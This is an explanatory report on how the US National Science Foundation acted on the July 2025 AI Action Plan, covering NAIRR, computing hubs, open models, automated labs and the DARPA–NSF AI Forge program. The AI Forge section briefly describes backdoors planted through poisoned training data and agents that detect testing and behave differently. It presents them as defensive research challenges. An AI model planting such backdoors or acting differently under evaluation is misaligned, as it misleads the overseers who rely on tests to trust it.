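# What the July 2025 AI Action Plan asked of the US National Science Foundation, and what the agency did

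## What the plan assigned to NSF

The White House published America's AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. It lists more than 90 actions on artificial intelligence for federal agencies. Sixteen involve the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research and science education, mostly at universities.

NSF has existed since 1950. In *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science*, Brian Stone (2026) traced it to a 1945 report by the engineer Vannevar Bush, who argued for lasting public support of science. Stone, the agency's chief of staff, was performing the duties of director in July 2025 and still was in September 2026. NSF spends most of its money on grants, which it usually awards through merit review. Researchers submit competing proposals, and outside experts, writing separately or meeting as a panel, judge each one on its intellectual merit (what it could add to knowledge)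 and its broader impacts (what good it could do for society). An NSF program officer then weighs their advice and recommends which proposals to fund. The process takes months.

NSF was a large funder of AI research well before the plan. The National AI Initiative Act, in force since January 2021, directed it to fund AI research and education and to set up a task force on a shared national computing resource, according to the charter for a January 2026 House Science Committee hearing, *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026). In 2024 NSF launched a pilot of that resource, the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers and teachers computing, data, models and software. Its other big AI program, the AI Research Institutes, dates from 2020. Zhang (2025), in *Trump Plan Highlights AI for Science*, reported 29 institutes, each with about $20 million over five years, or roughly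 $580 million in total. One earlier round, for seven institutes, brought $140 million from NSF and its partners.

### What a "recommended policy action" is

President Trump ordered the plan three days into his second term. Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gave three presidential advisers 180 days to write it. *Trump's Plan for AI*, a summary by CSET, a Georgetown University research center, identifies them as Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP); David Sacks, the special advisor for AI and crypto; and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, acting as national security adviser. NSF had a small part in the preparation. An office it hosts published the *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) on OSTP's behalf, which drew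 more than 10,000 public comments.

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* page divides the plan into three pillars: innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Each heading has a few paragraphs of reasoning, followed by a bulleted list of "Recommended Policy Actions". American Action Forum's *The AI Action Plan* and the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) both count 103 actions, so the usual figure of "more than 90" is somewhat low.

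A recommended policy action is neither a law nor an appropriation, the act of Congress that gives an agency its money. *President Trump's AI Action Plan* (2025), which the law firm Latham & Watkins wrote for its clients a week after the plan was published, says that the plan is not formally binding and does not require agencies to do anything. The plan's introduction, which the think tank CNAS reprinted with comments in *Noteworthy* (2025), says the objective is to "articulate policy recommendations". On the day the plan was published, Trump also signed three executive orders that bind agencies, but they cover the AI models the government buys, permits for data centers, and exports, not NSF's research tasks.

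NSF still had good reason to act on the list, within whatever money and legal authority it already had. It belongs to the executive branch, and OSTP, which led the drafting, also oversees the implementation, as the House Science Committee notes. OSTP and the White House budget office also issue the yearly memo on research priorities that agencies follow when they plan their budgets.

### The sixteen assignments

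The count of sixteen actions comes from the plan's full text, as reproduced by AGORA, an online archive of AI law and policy (*2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). Fourteen actions name NSF, and two name only NAIRR. Thirteen are in the first pillar, two are in the second, and one, on research security, is among the export controls in the third. That one is easy to miss, and the House committee's outline of the third pillar omits it.

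Besides OSTP, the White House office introduced above, three other bodies appear repeatedly in the table. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the Commerce Department's measurement agency, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the NIST unit that tests advanced AI models. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds high-risk research for the military.

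In the table, "co-leader" means that the plan lists NSF and others after the words "led by". "Implied" means that the plan either lists NSF with other agencies without naming a leader or gives it a job in a program it already runs.

| Area | Task | NSF's role | Other agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing and open models | Help create a financial market for computing power, so that academics and startups need not sign long contracts | Partner, through the NAIRR pilot | NIST, OSTP |
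| | Work with technology companies to give researchers more private-sector computing, models, data and software through the NAIRR pilot | Leader (implied) | None named |
| | Build the foundations of a lean, lasting organization to run NAIRR | Leader (implied) | None named |
| Data and laboratories | Invest in automated laboratories that scientists can use through the cloud | Co-leader (implied) | Energy, NIST, other federal partners |
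| | Set up secure computing environments for work on restricted federal data | Co-leader (implied) | Energy |
| | Create a public portal for the National Secure Data Service demonstration, an NSF project on access to restricted data | Leader (implied) | None named |
| | Explore a program to sequence the genomes of life on federal lands | Partner | National Science and Technology Council (leads), Agriculture, Energy, Interior, National Institutes of Health, Cooperative Ecosystem Studies Units |
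| Interpretability and robustness | Launch a technology program on AI interpretability, control and adversarial robustness | Partner | DARPA (leads), CAISI |
| | Coordinate a hackathon in which academics test AI systems for transparency, effectiveness, control and security flaws | Co-leader (implied) | Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, CAISI |
| Evaluation and testbeds | Support the science of measuring and evaluating AI models | Co-leader | NIST, Energy, other science agencies |
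| | Invest in testbeds, secure real-world settings for trying out AI systems | Co-leader (implied) | Energy |
| Workforce | Make AI skills a core objective of education and workforce funding | Co-leader | Labor, Education, Commerce |
| | Support industry-driven training for jobs in AI infrastructure | Co-leader (implied) | Labor, Energy, Education, Commerce |
| | Introduce middle and high school students to those jobs | Co-leader | Labor, Education |
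| Manufacturing | Invest in new manufacturing technologies, including through small-business research programs | Co-leader (implied) | Defense, Commerce, Energy, others |
| Research security | Develop and share measures to protect technology, including in basic research and higher education | Partner | Commerce and State (lead), National Security Council, Energy |

The plan never lists NSF alone after the words "led by", but it gives the agency three tasks more or less to itself. All three extend work NSF was already doing, two on NAIRR and one on the data service.

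The interpretability program is the clearest case of NSF in a supporting role. Interpretability is research into why an AI system produces the outputs it does; control, in the government's usage, means techniques that make a system reliably carry out human intent; adversarial robustness is the ability to keep working when someone is trying to make the system fail. University researchers do a good deal of this work, and one could imagine NSF in charge of it. But the White House justified the program by the difficulty of using unpredictable models in defense and "other applications where lives are at stake", and put DARPA in the lead, with CAISI and NSF as collaborators. (The agencies now run it as AI Forge.)

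The plan names NIST, the Department of Energy and NSF, in that order, to lead on evaluation. Under the neighboring items, NIST and CAISI write the guidelines that other agencies will use to evaluate AI systems, and CAISI convenes the meetings. Judging by these assignments, NSF's role is to support the underlying research and the testbeds, for which the plan suggests agriculture, transportation and healthcare delivery as settings.

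The three computing tasks appear under the heading "Encourage Open-Source and Open-Weight AI". An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The White House reasoned that academics often need a model's weights and training data to do rigorous experiments, and that they also need large amounts of computing power, which they can seldom afford on the long contracts that cloud companies want. NAIRR helps provide the computing power. To address the contract problem, the plan proposes a spot and forward market for computing, like those for commodities. NSF is an odd partner for this, since it gives grants and has no particular experience with financial markets. None of the actions under the heading involves NSF building an open model.

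The plan sets no dollar amount or deadline for any of the sixteen items. On the day of its release, Paul Steidler noted in *Five Things to Know from Today's White House AI Action Plan* that the plan does not call for large federal appropriations. The wording is also loose. NSF should "invest" in laboratories and testbeds, but a $5 million program and a $500 million one would both count. It should "prioritize" AI skills in existing funding, which it could do by rewording a call for proposals. Outsiders therefore have little basis for calling NSF late or stingy on any item, but they can check whether something exists, how big it is, and whether it matches the description.

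NSF had also already started on the research security task. On 10 July 2025, two weeks before the plan, it updated its rules for grantees to include a training requirement, a yearly certification about foreign talent-recruitment programs and a prohibition on Confucius Institutes, the Chinese-funded language and culture centers. The plan added a common effort that Commerce and State would lead and take to allied countries.

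Several actions that do not mention NSF would still affect it as a grantmaker. One would change merit review directly by having reviewers of new proposals consider the datasets that a researcher released from earlier funded work. Another would require federally funded researchers to disclose the non-sensitive datasets that their AI models use. A third would have agencies with discretionary AI funding consider how a state regulates AI, which is unrelated to a proposal's quality. OSTP was also to publish a new national strategic plan for AI research to guide what agencies like NSF fund.

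In Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan*, Raj Korpan objected that the administration was giving NSF "sweeping mandates" while gutting the agency. "Mandates" is too strong for a list of recommendations in which NSF mostly shares the work. His concern about capacity is harder to dismiss, because Zhang reported that the administration's budget request would increase AI funding in many of NSF's research directorates while cutting their overall budgets by 40% to 75%.

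### The last week of July 2025

NSF responded on the day the plan came out with *Statement from NSF Chief of Staff Brian Stone*, which promised four initiatives "over the coming weeks": new AI Research Institutes, a partnership to build large language model infrastructure for science, testbeds for evaluating AI systems, and the next phase of NAIRR. The testbeds and NAIRR correspond to actions in the plan. The language model project fits the plan's heading on open models, though no action calls for it. The plan does not mention the institutes.

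NSF still acted on the institutes first. On 29 July it announced $100 million for five of them and a hub that connects the whole network, in partnership with the bank Capital One and the chipmaker Intel. NSF did not say how much each partner was paying.

Two of the institutes were new. One, led by Cornell University, works on materials for energy, sustainability and quantum technologies and will build a cloud portal combining language models with experimental data, simulations and scientific papers. The other, led by Brown University, works on AI assistants that are safer and adapt better to individual users. The other three institutes were renewals from the first group, funded in 2020. The University of Texas at Austin works on the foundations of machine learning and will extend its generative AI research to protein engineering and clinical imaging. The University of Colorado at Boulder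 builds AI partners that help groups of schoolchildren learn together. By NSF's count, its tools and curricula had reached more than 6,000 middle-school students and educators. The University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign develops AI that helps chemists design and make molecules, such as drugs and catalysts. The University of California, Davis, runs the hub, which grew out of a pilot begun in 2022.

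NSF presented the awards as aligned with the plan, and their subjects do fit it, but they were almost certainly not a response to it. Institute awards run for five years, so the 2020 group was already due for renewal in 2025, and merit review of a competition this size takes longer than the six days between the plan and the awards. The program has continued since then. GovCIO's *One Year Later*, a review of the plan's first year, lists NSF's plans for additional institutes among the agencies' follow-up work.

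## Computing, data and open models for researchers

The plan asked NSF to bring more private-sector resources into the NAIRR pilot and to set up an organization that could run NAIRR long term. NSF continued the pilot and took a year to choose the organization. During that year, it also started programs for open models and regional computing, which the plan had not requested. It put far more money into automated laboratories than it had first offered.

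### How NAIRR works

Through NAIRR, federal agencies and companies provide university groups with computing time, datasets, AI models, software licenses, classroom tools and expert help. The companies include NVIDIA, OpenAI and Microsoft, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure*. A researcher whose request succeeds gets, for example, time on a supercomputer or a commercial cloud, but no cash.

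NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), the call for proposals to run NAIRR, describes how the pilot handles requests. Researchers and teachers start at the pilot's web portal. Some of the datasets, models and software in its catalog are open to everyone, but users must apply for computing time and other scarce resources by responding to an opportunity posted on the portal. NSF funds teams to review the requests and allocate the resources. These teams also help new users get started, answer support tickets, hold office hours and run training sessions. The portal lists each successful project with an abstract and the lead researcher's name.

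The pilot grew out of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, according to MeriTalk. Trump later revoked the order, but an NSF spokesman told FedScoop in 2025 that the pilot was still operating. It was due to end in January 2026, two years after its launch, but NSF kept it running.

NSF and its partners have described the pilot's size in several ways, and the numbers do not all count the same thing.

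| Date | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 10 and 25 | Other federal agencies, and companies and nonprofits, that joined NSF at the launch |
| First 18 months, to mid-2025 | More than 400, in 48 states | Research teams and educators |
| September 2025 | 14 and 28 | Other federal agencies, and private-sector and nonprofit partners |
| First 2.5 years, to mid-2026 | About 900, in all 50 states | Research teams and educators |
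| September 2026 | More than 800 | Research projects |
| September 2026 | More than 25 | Private-sector partners, including nonprofits |

The figures of 800 and 900 came out at the same time. The larger one includes educators, who use NAIRR for teaching, which probably explains most of the difference. Growth has sped up. The pilot took 18 months to reach its first 400 or so teams and educators, and about a year to add the next 500. The number of partners appears to have changed little since 2025, though "over 25" is an imprecise figure.

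NSF regards the pilot as proof of the demand for a national AI resource, but these figures are better evidence of the pilot's reach. They do not include how much computing each team received or how many applicants NSF turned away, so it is hard to know how far supply falls short of demand.

### The Operations Center

The plan called for a "lean and sustainable" operations capability for NAIRR. NSF issued its call for proposals (NSF 25-546) on 2 September 2025, six weeks after the plan came out. The call offered one award of up to $35 million, for up to five years, to create the NAIRR Operations Center. Each university, nonprofit, company or federal laboratory could submit one proposal. Letters of intent were due by 15 December 2025 and full proposals by 4 February 2026.

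NSF chose a cooperative agreement for the award, which resembles a grant except that the agency stays closely involved in the work. It wanted strong central management and was wary of large coalitions. The center's director must spend more than half their time on the job. The leadership team should come from a single institution, with a second allowed if the first lacks a necessary skill.

The winner, announced on 1 September 2026, was the San Diego Supercomputer Center at the University of California San Diego, working with the Texas Advanced Computing Center at the University of Texas at Austin. Bruch (2026), in *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem*, an article for the San Diego center, put the award at the full $35 million over five years. Frank Würthwein, who heads the San Diego center, also directs the new one. Its duties are to:

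- coordinate the agencies, companies and universities that supply resources;
- connect computing, data, models and software so that researchers can use them together;
- build and run a single national portal;
- provide documentation, training and user support;
- set up a forum for users, with a chair and board that they elect themselves;
- take over suitable functions from the pilot;
- identify what keeps researchers, teachers and students from using AI in their work.

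The center's detailed execution plan was due around the start of December 2026, counting from the announcement. Its portal should replace the pilot's by September 2027, and the center must also tell NSF by then how it will handle allocations and user support. The existing teams do that work in the meantime, so little has changed for someone who applies today. NSF will review the center's performance after two years. Continued funding depends on that performance, NSF's priorities and the money available, and a successful center can apply for another five years.

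The $35 million over five years, or $7 million a year if spread evenly, is for staff, software and coordination. The center may not spend it on its own research projects. It also may not buy or operate the computers that researchers use, although it can run some supporting hardware, and it may not hold competitions to select and fund new resources.

That is a small sum beside the estimate from the NAIRR task force, an expert group that Congress had ordered. Its final report, of January 2023, put the cost of a full NAIRR at $2.6 billion over six years, or more than $430 million a year. The two figures cover different things, since $2.25 billion of the task force's total was for the computers, data and other resources themselves. A closer comparison is with the organization that the task force wanted to manage NAIRR, which it expected to cost $55 million to $65 million a year. The new center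 gets about an eighth of that, in keeping with the plan's call for a "lean" operation. This comparison is still loose, because NSF pays the pilot's operations teams separately and may give the center more duties, and possibly more money, in a later phase.

### Where the computing comes from, and what Congress has done

The Operations Center cannot buy computers, so NAIRR's capacity depends on what others supply. Some comes from supercomputers that NSF already funds, and the pilot could start quickly because NSF expanded those investments. Other agencies and the private partners contribute the rest. The Texas center is also building a large new NSF facility, the Leadership-Class Computing Facility. The center's executive director, Dan Stanzione, told Bruch that the facility would provide the computing and data infrastructure that NAIRR users need for research at scale.

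This arrangement costs NSF little and gives academics access to commercial systems that the government might not buy for them. But a company can contribute less next year if it needs its chips for paying customers. The plan asked NSF to deepen these partnerships but did not propose a federal computing budget that would keep NAIRR running if the partners stopped contributing.

Congress has not put NAIRR into law either. In July 2023, members of both parties introduced the first CREATE AI Act, which would have established NAIRR permanently under NSF's oversight. Axios (2024) reported that committees in both chambers had approved it by September 2024, but it went no further. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Don Beyer, a Democrat, introduced a new House version in 2025, and senators introduced a Senate version in 2026.

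The House Science Committee approved the House bill by 29 votes to none in June 2026. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) indicates that the session was on 25 June. The committee added a requirement that NAIRR's resources be interoperable (able to work together). There is no sign that the full House has voted on the bill since then. The bill will lapse if the current Congress, which ends on 3 January 2027, does not pass it.

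The legislation would give NAIRR a firmer legal footing if passed, but would not necessarily pay for any chips. MeriTalk reported that under the House bill as introduced, NAIRR would run on donations from federal agencies and industry, with no new appropriations. The committee said its replacement text made only conforming and technical changes, so the funding model has probably survived.

### Regional hubs

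NSF's next computing program also relies on others to provide the hardware. In August 2026 NSF announced the State and Regional AI Infrastructure Hubs, a $100 million initiative to give researchers, teachers and students more access to computing through groups of universities, companies, charities, and state and local governments. NSF traced the idea to a report that OSTP's Michael Kratsios published in July 2026, and to the White House's research priorities for fiscal year 2028. The AI Action Plan doesn't call for the hubs, although they serve the same aim as the plan's NAIRR tasks.

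NSF's *U.S. National Science Foundation State and Regional Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Hubs* (2026) requires each regional group to raise all the money for its computers, cloud services, data and software. The group must show that it has these resources or is acquiring them, and that they will be available throughout the five-year award. NSF pays for coordinators, system administrators, and specialists who help scientists run their work on the computers. It also pays to train faculty and develop course materials.

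NSF expects to make about ten awards in each round, with at most one per state or multi-state region. A typical hub would get $4 million to $12 million over five years, or $800,000 to $2.4 million a year. The $100 million is the top of an expected range that starts at $40 million. The first deadline was 4 November 2026, and there is another each November after that. Merit review is still to come, so the first hubs will probably start in 2027.

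Kratsios argued that partners who pool their money can obtain more computing than any federal program could provide alone. That is plausible for regions with wealthy universities or a willing state government. Universities do form such groups. In October 2026, the University of Kentucky joined 14 other universities in a computing consortium, according to its *UK partners with regional universities in super intelligence computing consortium*. NVIDIA, AMD, Intel and Dell are among the companies that intend to support participants in the NSF program, but NSF did not say how much each would contribute.

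NSF justified the program by citing "highly uneven" access to AI infrastructure across the country, but the program's terms favor places that can already raise money. A region with no big donor and an uninterested legislature would struggle to qualify. To limit the problem, NSF offers planning grants to groups that need more time, encourages state support without requiring it, and asks applicants how they will serve smaller institutions and community colleges. These measures should help small colleges in regions that win a hub, but they do less for regions that cannot assemble one.

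### Open models

NSF moved much faster on open models, at least in its announcements. On 14 August 2025, three weeks after the plan's release, it announced a partnership with the chipmaker NVIDIA and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit laboratory in Seattle. The project is called Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science (OMAI). Multimodal models handle images or other kinds of data as well as text. NSF is contributing $75 million and NVIDIA $77 million. NVIDIA's share consists of technology, resources and expertise, according to CPS-VO's *NSF & NVIDIA Partner to Develop Fully Open AI Models*, a notice on a website for researchers.

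Ai2 leads the project and works with teams at the University of Washington, the University of New Hampshire, the University of New Mexico and the University of Hawaii at Hilo. They aim to train language models on scientific data and literature so that scientists can use them to analyze research, write code, make visualizations and connect new findings to old ones. NSF named materials science and predicting what proteins do as early applications, along with work on the weaknesses of language models.

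The models are to be fully open, not just open-weight. Ai2 typically publishes the training data and code with the finished model, so other researchers can trace a behavior to its source or change one training step and see what happens. The plan supports open models for similar reasons.

Kratsios said the partnership "puts the Action Plan to work". The partnership fits the plan but began before it. The first two digits of an NSF award number give the fiscal year in which the agency received the proposal. This award is number 2413244, so Ai2 applied by September 2024, under the previous administration. As with the AI Research Institutes, NSF announced a project already in its pipeline and presented it as a response to the plan.

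The project has produced a steady stream of releases. Ai2's *NSF OMAI* page lists these among its results up to March 2026:

| Date | Release | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Olmo 3 | Ai2's main family of language models |
| November 2025 | DR Tulu | A training method for AI agents that research a question and write a long answer |
| December 2025 | Molmo 2 | Models that analyze videos and sets of images |
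| December 2025 | Bolmo | An adaptation of Olmo 3 that processes text as individual bytes |
| January 2026 | SERA | Coding agents that adapt to a user's own software |
| March 2026 | Olmo Hybrid | A language model with 7 billion parameters and a design that needs less data and computing |
| March 2026 | MolmoPoint | A model that can point to parts of an image |

Ai2 updated the main family within a month, releasing Olmo 3.1 on 12 December 2025, according to its *Olmo 3*. In the last week of November 2026, Ai2 published Olmicro, five small language models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, along with copies saved at many points during training. Researchers can use these copies to study when a model acquires an ability, or to restart training partway through with a different method. A day later, Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2* presented a new research agent with 4 billion parameters.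 Ai2's announcement of Olmicro does not credit the NSF project, so Olmicro may have had other funding.

Most of the listed releases are general-purpose models and tools, less specialized than the science models NSF described in 2025. DR Tulu is perhaps the closest to those. The stronger evidence of the releases' value so far comes from research on AI itself. Ai2 reports that independent researchers have used its open releases to find unintended behavior and gaps in medical knowledge, and to investigate where a model's reasoning ability comes from. Outsiders cannot do much of this research with a commercial model because they cannot see how the company trained it.

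### Automated laboratories and restricted data

The largest sum went to automated laboratories, through the Programmable Cloud Laboratories program. A scientist in one state writes an experiment as a computer program, and automated equipment in another state carries it out and sends back the data. AI systems can analyze the results and suggest what to try next. Researchers could run experiments that their own universities have no equipment for.

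NSF initially offered up to $100 million. By August 2026 it had raised that to $380 million for 20 teams over four years. The total is more than ten times the budget of the NAIRR Operations Center. The Astera Institute, a philanthropy, is adding about $20 million to help the laboratories share data in common formats and publish results faster. The teams work in biology, chemistry, materials, electronics and other fields, and some include Department of Energy national laboratories. NSF counts the awards as a contribution to the Genesis Mission, the administration's effort to use AI for scientific discovery.

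This program is the easiest in this area to match to the plan. The awards are large and pay for what the plan described. The teams still have to build the network, so it is too early to tell whether outside scientists will find the laboratories easy to use.

Progress on restricted data is harder to see. For the NAIRR pilot, NSF had already invited demonstration projects on the secure environments that the plan asked for. The Operations Center will set security requirements for NAIRR's users and resources, but NSF expects it to rely at first on data systems that others have built, so the center is unlikely to create the new environments itself.

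NSF is also funding data infrastructure through other programs that will work with the center. It announced $83 million in awards through one of them, Integrated Data Systems and Services. Another aims to make existing scientific datasets more useful for AI. Both programs concern research data in general, and neither replaces secure access to restricted federal records.

Congress authorized the National Secure Data Service demonstration in 2022 to test ways of linking and analyzing confidential government data without exposing the people in it. The plan asked NSF to create a public portal for the demonstration. This project is separate from the NAIRR portal, and NSF's announcements of the Operations Center competition and its winner don't mention the data service's portal.

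The same two announcements do not mention the financial market for computing power. In such a market, a laboratory could buy a few weeks of chip time at the going price, or fix a price now for time it will need next year. To address the same problem of unaffordable contracts, NAIRR instead hands out donated capacity, and the hubs have universities pool their money to acquire their own. Neither creates a price at which anyone could trade, and none of the Operations Center's listed duties would move NAIRR toward such a market.

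## Interpretability, robustness and evaluation research

The plan's tasks on interpretability, robustness and evaluation were much closer to NSF's usual work than the task involving a market for computing power was. NSF had been funding AI safety research since 2023.

### The earlier safety program

Most of this work went through Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a grant program that NSF opened in February 2023 with two philanthropies, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. A learning-enabled system is anything with a machine-learning component, such as a chatbot or a self-driving car. NSF planned to spend $20 million in two equal yearly rounds, with about nine awards in each, according to its call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023). Smaller projects could get up to $800,000 over three years and larger ones up to $1.5 million over four.

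Applicants had to define what "safe" meant for their system, state the conditions under which it would stay safe, and support the claim with mathematics or experiments. NSF reasoned that testing a model on a fixed set of examples gives little assurance about new situations. It also invited work on inspecting a model's internal logic for faults that testing from the outside would miss, which is a form of interpretability research. But NSF excluded research on securing systems against adversaries, so the program covered only part of what the plan later asked for.

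In October 2023 NSF announced the first 11 projects, worth $10.9 million. Many dealt with machines that act in the physical world. A Princeton team would build software that monitors a robot or self-driving car and intervenes when the machine is about to do something unsafe, and a University of Virginia team would look for faults in driving software by generating rare but realistic accidents. Harvard researchers sought mathematical assurances that generative AI systems like ChatGPT will not stray from their intended behavior.

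Open Philanthropy gave NSF $5 million to regrant through the program, a quarter of the planned total. Open Philanthropy categorized the grant under potential risks from advanced AI. The two philanthropies could observe the review process, but NSF made the decisions.

The program has no successor under the same name. Its last deadline was in January 2024, and NSF now lists it as archived. The original call covered only two years, so its end need not reflect a change of policy. Some of the research continues, including a second-round project at George Mason University on testing and repairing self-driving software in near-collisions, which runs until September 2027, according to CPS-VO.

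### How AI Forge took shape

AI Forge is DARPA and NSF's joint program for the plan's interpretability, control and robustness task. It began with a workshop in January 2026 to agree on a list of research problems. Eight frontier AI companies (those building the most capable models) attended, along with chief AI officers from more than 15 military and intelligence agencies. DARPA has not named the companies, and its account of the workshop doesn't mention any universities, although universities are supposed to do the research.

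DARPA's *AI Forge* report came out on 1 June 2026, ten months after the plan. It lists 15 challenges, five each in interpretability, control and adversarial robustness. On the same day, the agency asked universities to describe what they could contribute.

DARPA's *Request for Information* (2026) gave universities three weeks to reply. Each could send one response of up to eight pages, authorized by a senior official, and DARPA would not read submissions from individual professors. DARPA asked about research strengths and whether the university had ever signed a subcontract with government terms within 30 days of being selected. It also asked whether the university could handle classified work, though the projects are unclassified basic research.

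Nearly 130 universities replied, which DARPA took as proof of "urgent, nationwide demand" for the program. That is a generous reading, because an expression of interest takes little effort and commits a university to nothing. Still, the terms clearly did not deter most of the big research universities. The 129 institutions listed on the program's website in August 2026 included MIT, Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon and Harvard, but not Stanford or Princeton.

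DARPA promised to revise the challenges every six months and has done so once. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, the home page of the program's site, carried the second list by late November 2026. The list has nine challenges in four areas: two in interpretability, three in control, two in robustness and two in a new area, assurance. Assurance means having enough evidence to trust a system for a particular job, and to keep trusting it as conditions change.

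The revision moved some topics to different groups. Checking scientific results produced by AI was under interpretability in June and is now under assurance. Other topics are harder to trace. No title on the new list matches the June challenge on common benchmarks for robustness, though DARPA may have merged it into a broader one.

### What the challenges ask for

Many interpretability methods can show that an internal feature was active when a model gave an answer, but the feature may have had nothing to do with the answer. If a model labels a vehicle in a satellite image as a missile launcher, for example, an analyst would want to know whether the model was responding to the vehicle's shape or to the type of road the vehicle was parked on. One way to find out is to suppress the model's "road" feature and see whether the label changes. DARPA wants causal tests of this general kind to work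 on large models, and to predict how a model will behave under stress as well as explain what it has already done.

**Tracing delayed failures.** An AI agent might order the wrong spare part at step 400 of a task because it misread a document at step 12. The people using it may not have access to the model's internals, for example because a company keeps them secret. The goal of this challenge is to build tools that keep trustworthy records of an agent's interactions and use them to test competing explanations for the failure.

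**Surviving poisoned training data.** Developers train large models on so much text from the internet that nobody can check it all. An attacker who plants a small number of doctored files can create a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only in particular circumstances. DARPA thinks it is probably impossible to guarantee clean data at this scale. It therefore wants training methods that limit how much any suspect part of the data can affect the model, and tests that reveal a backdoor even when nobody can find the files that caused it.

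A computer can run the code an AI system writes or check its formal proofs. An explanation of how a disease develops, or a choice of which experiment to do next, is much harder to judge, especially if the system knows more than the reviewers. DARPA is looking for ways to combine the opinions of human experts and AI judges, and to test whether the judges are reliable.

**Making test results predict real performance.** Most current benchmarks are fixed sets of tasks. A capable agent may recognize that it is being tested and behave differently, and a fixed test is a poor measure of how the agent copes with unexpected events. The June report proposes tests that change over time and deliberately disrupt the agent's surroundings. It also proposes estimating rare but catastrophic failures, which an average score can hide.

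The AI control challenges concern both today's systems and more capable future ones.

### How a Project Venture is chosen

AI Forge pays for research through Project Ventures, university projects of up to a year. Riverside Research, a nonprofit, administers the competition, and the company GovSignals runs the website. GovSignals' *About AI Forge* describes the process:

1. Universities join the program's forum, and Riverside Research sends members a call for proposals.
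2. A team submits a five-page abstract on one challenge, with the key researchers' CVs and a letter of endorsement from its university. Each university gets one abstract per cycle.
3. A Governing Council reads the abstracts and invites some of the teams to a Pitch Day.
4. The teams present their ideas, and the council picks the winners.
5. Riverside Research negotiates a subcontract with each winning university. The project then runs for 12 months and ends with a demonstration to the council.

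In the first cycle, a project could cost at most $1.5 million, including overhead. This was toward the lower end of the range DARPA had suggested in June, $750,000 to $3 million or more. The limit doesn't cover cloud computing and model access. Teams estimate how much of these they need but leave the cost out of their budgets. Winners should release their results under a permissive open-source license, preferably Apache 2.0, which lets anyone use and modify the work.

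Only US citizens and permanent residents may lead or co-lead a project. A researcher on an H-1B work visa can be the technical lead, which is a separate role. Every foreign participant, including permanent residents, must file extra forms and identity documents and get approval before joining the pitch phase. National laboratories cannot take part, but companies can join a team if Riverside Research approves.

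The earlier safety program, which used merit review, had the same maximum award, so it makes a good comparison:

| | Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | Project Venture, first cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Largest award | $1.5 million | $1.5 million, plus computing |
| Longest term | Four years | 12 months |
| Application | 15-page project description | Five-page abstract, then a pitch |
| Applications per university | No limit | One |
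| Who judges | Usually three to ten outside experts advise, and NSF decides | The Governing Council |
| Citizenship rule for leaders | None in the call | US citizen or permanent resident |
| Defense against attackers | Excluded | A main research area |

At the maximum, a Project Venture has four times as much money per year as one of the older grants but lasts a quarter as long. Its short application also saves researchers a lot of writing. NSF tries to answer applicants within six months, while AI Forge expects to issue a new call about every six months.

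The bigger change is in who selects projects and how openly they do it. Under NSF's merit review, applicants get the outside experts' reviews with the names removed. AI Forge also has a technical review, but the only feedback to teams mentioned in its published procedure is notice from Riverside Research of whether they were selected. The site doesn't name the Governing Council's members, but it lists 13 government sponsors, all of them military or intelligence bodies except NSF and CAISI. If the council has a similar makeup, a project's usefulness to military and intelligence agencies will probably count for more than it would at NSF.

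The limit of one abstract also moves part of the competition inside the universities. Carnegie Mellon, with its large AI faculty, can submit only one, the same as a college with a handful of AI researchers, so its administrators have to choose among their own professors before the council sees anything. Researchers can partly get around this by joining another university's team, which doesn't count against the limit.

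### Awards and money so far

There was no public sign of a first award by late November 2026. The first cycle had closed by August, when the program's website showed zero active Project Ventures. In late November its home page listed no winners and still gave 23 October as the date for a new schedule. The council may have chosen teams whose contracts are still under negotiation, but neither DARPA nor NSF has announced any.

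NSF's share of the money is also unknown. NSF gave no figure when it announced AI Forge, and the military agency DARPA's own announcement, *AI Forge* (2026), gives neither a total budget nor each agency's share. "Jointly developed" could mean that NSF pays half, or that it mainly contributes staff time and university contacts.

The first cycle was probably small by NSF's standards. DARPA expects to make "several" awards a year. Five awards at the maximum of $1.5 million each would cost $7.5 million, not counting computing. That is about 1% of the more than $700 million that NSF invests in AI each year, according to its *Super Intelligence* page.

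### Evaluation, testbeds and the hackathon

The plan named NSF as one of the leaders on the science of measuring AI, but NSF does not appear to have launched a dedicated program. Its most visible contribution is through AI Forge, which includes several challenges on evaluation.

The work has gone mainly to NIST. NIST counts 17 tasks for CAISI under the plan, including measurement science. Leading AI companies also voluntarily let CAISI help evaluate their most capable models before release. NIST runs a consortium of outside organizations that launched in 2024 with about 200 industry partners. The National reported that NIST had dropped "safety" from the consortium's name and given it six task groups on measurement and evaluation, a change NIST linked to carrying out the plan. NSF could still fund university research on measurement through its general computer science grants, but that would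 be hard to distinguish from what it funded before.

NSF has done slightly more on testbeds. In August 2025 it announced just over $2 million in planning grants for "AI-ready test beds", which it presented as implementing the plan. *NSF Awards Grants to Universities for AI Test Beds* (Brooks, 2025) gives the number of universities as both four and five, so the grants average roughly $400,000 to $500,000 each.

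As with the AI Research Institutes, this work began before the plan. NSF had launched the testbed initiative in line with President Biden's 2023 order on AI. Under the original call, researchers would use the testbeds partly for safety work, developing and assessing red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave.

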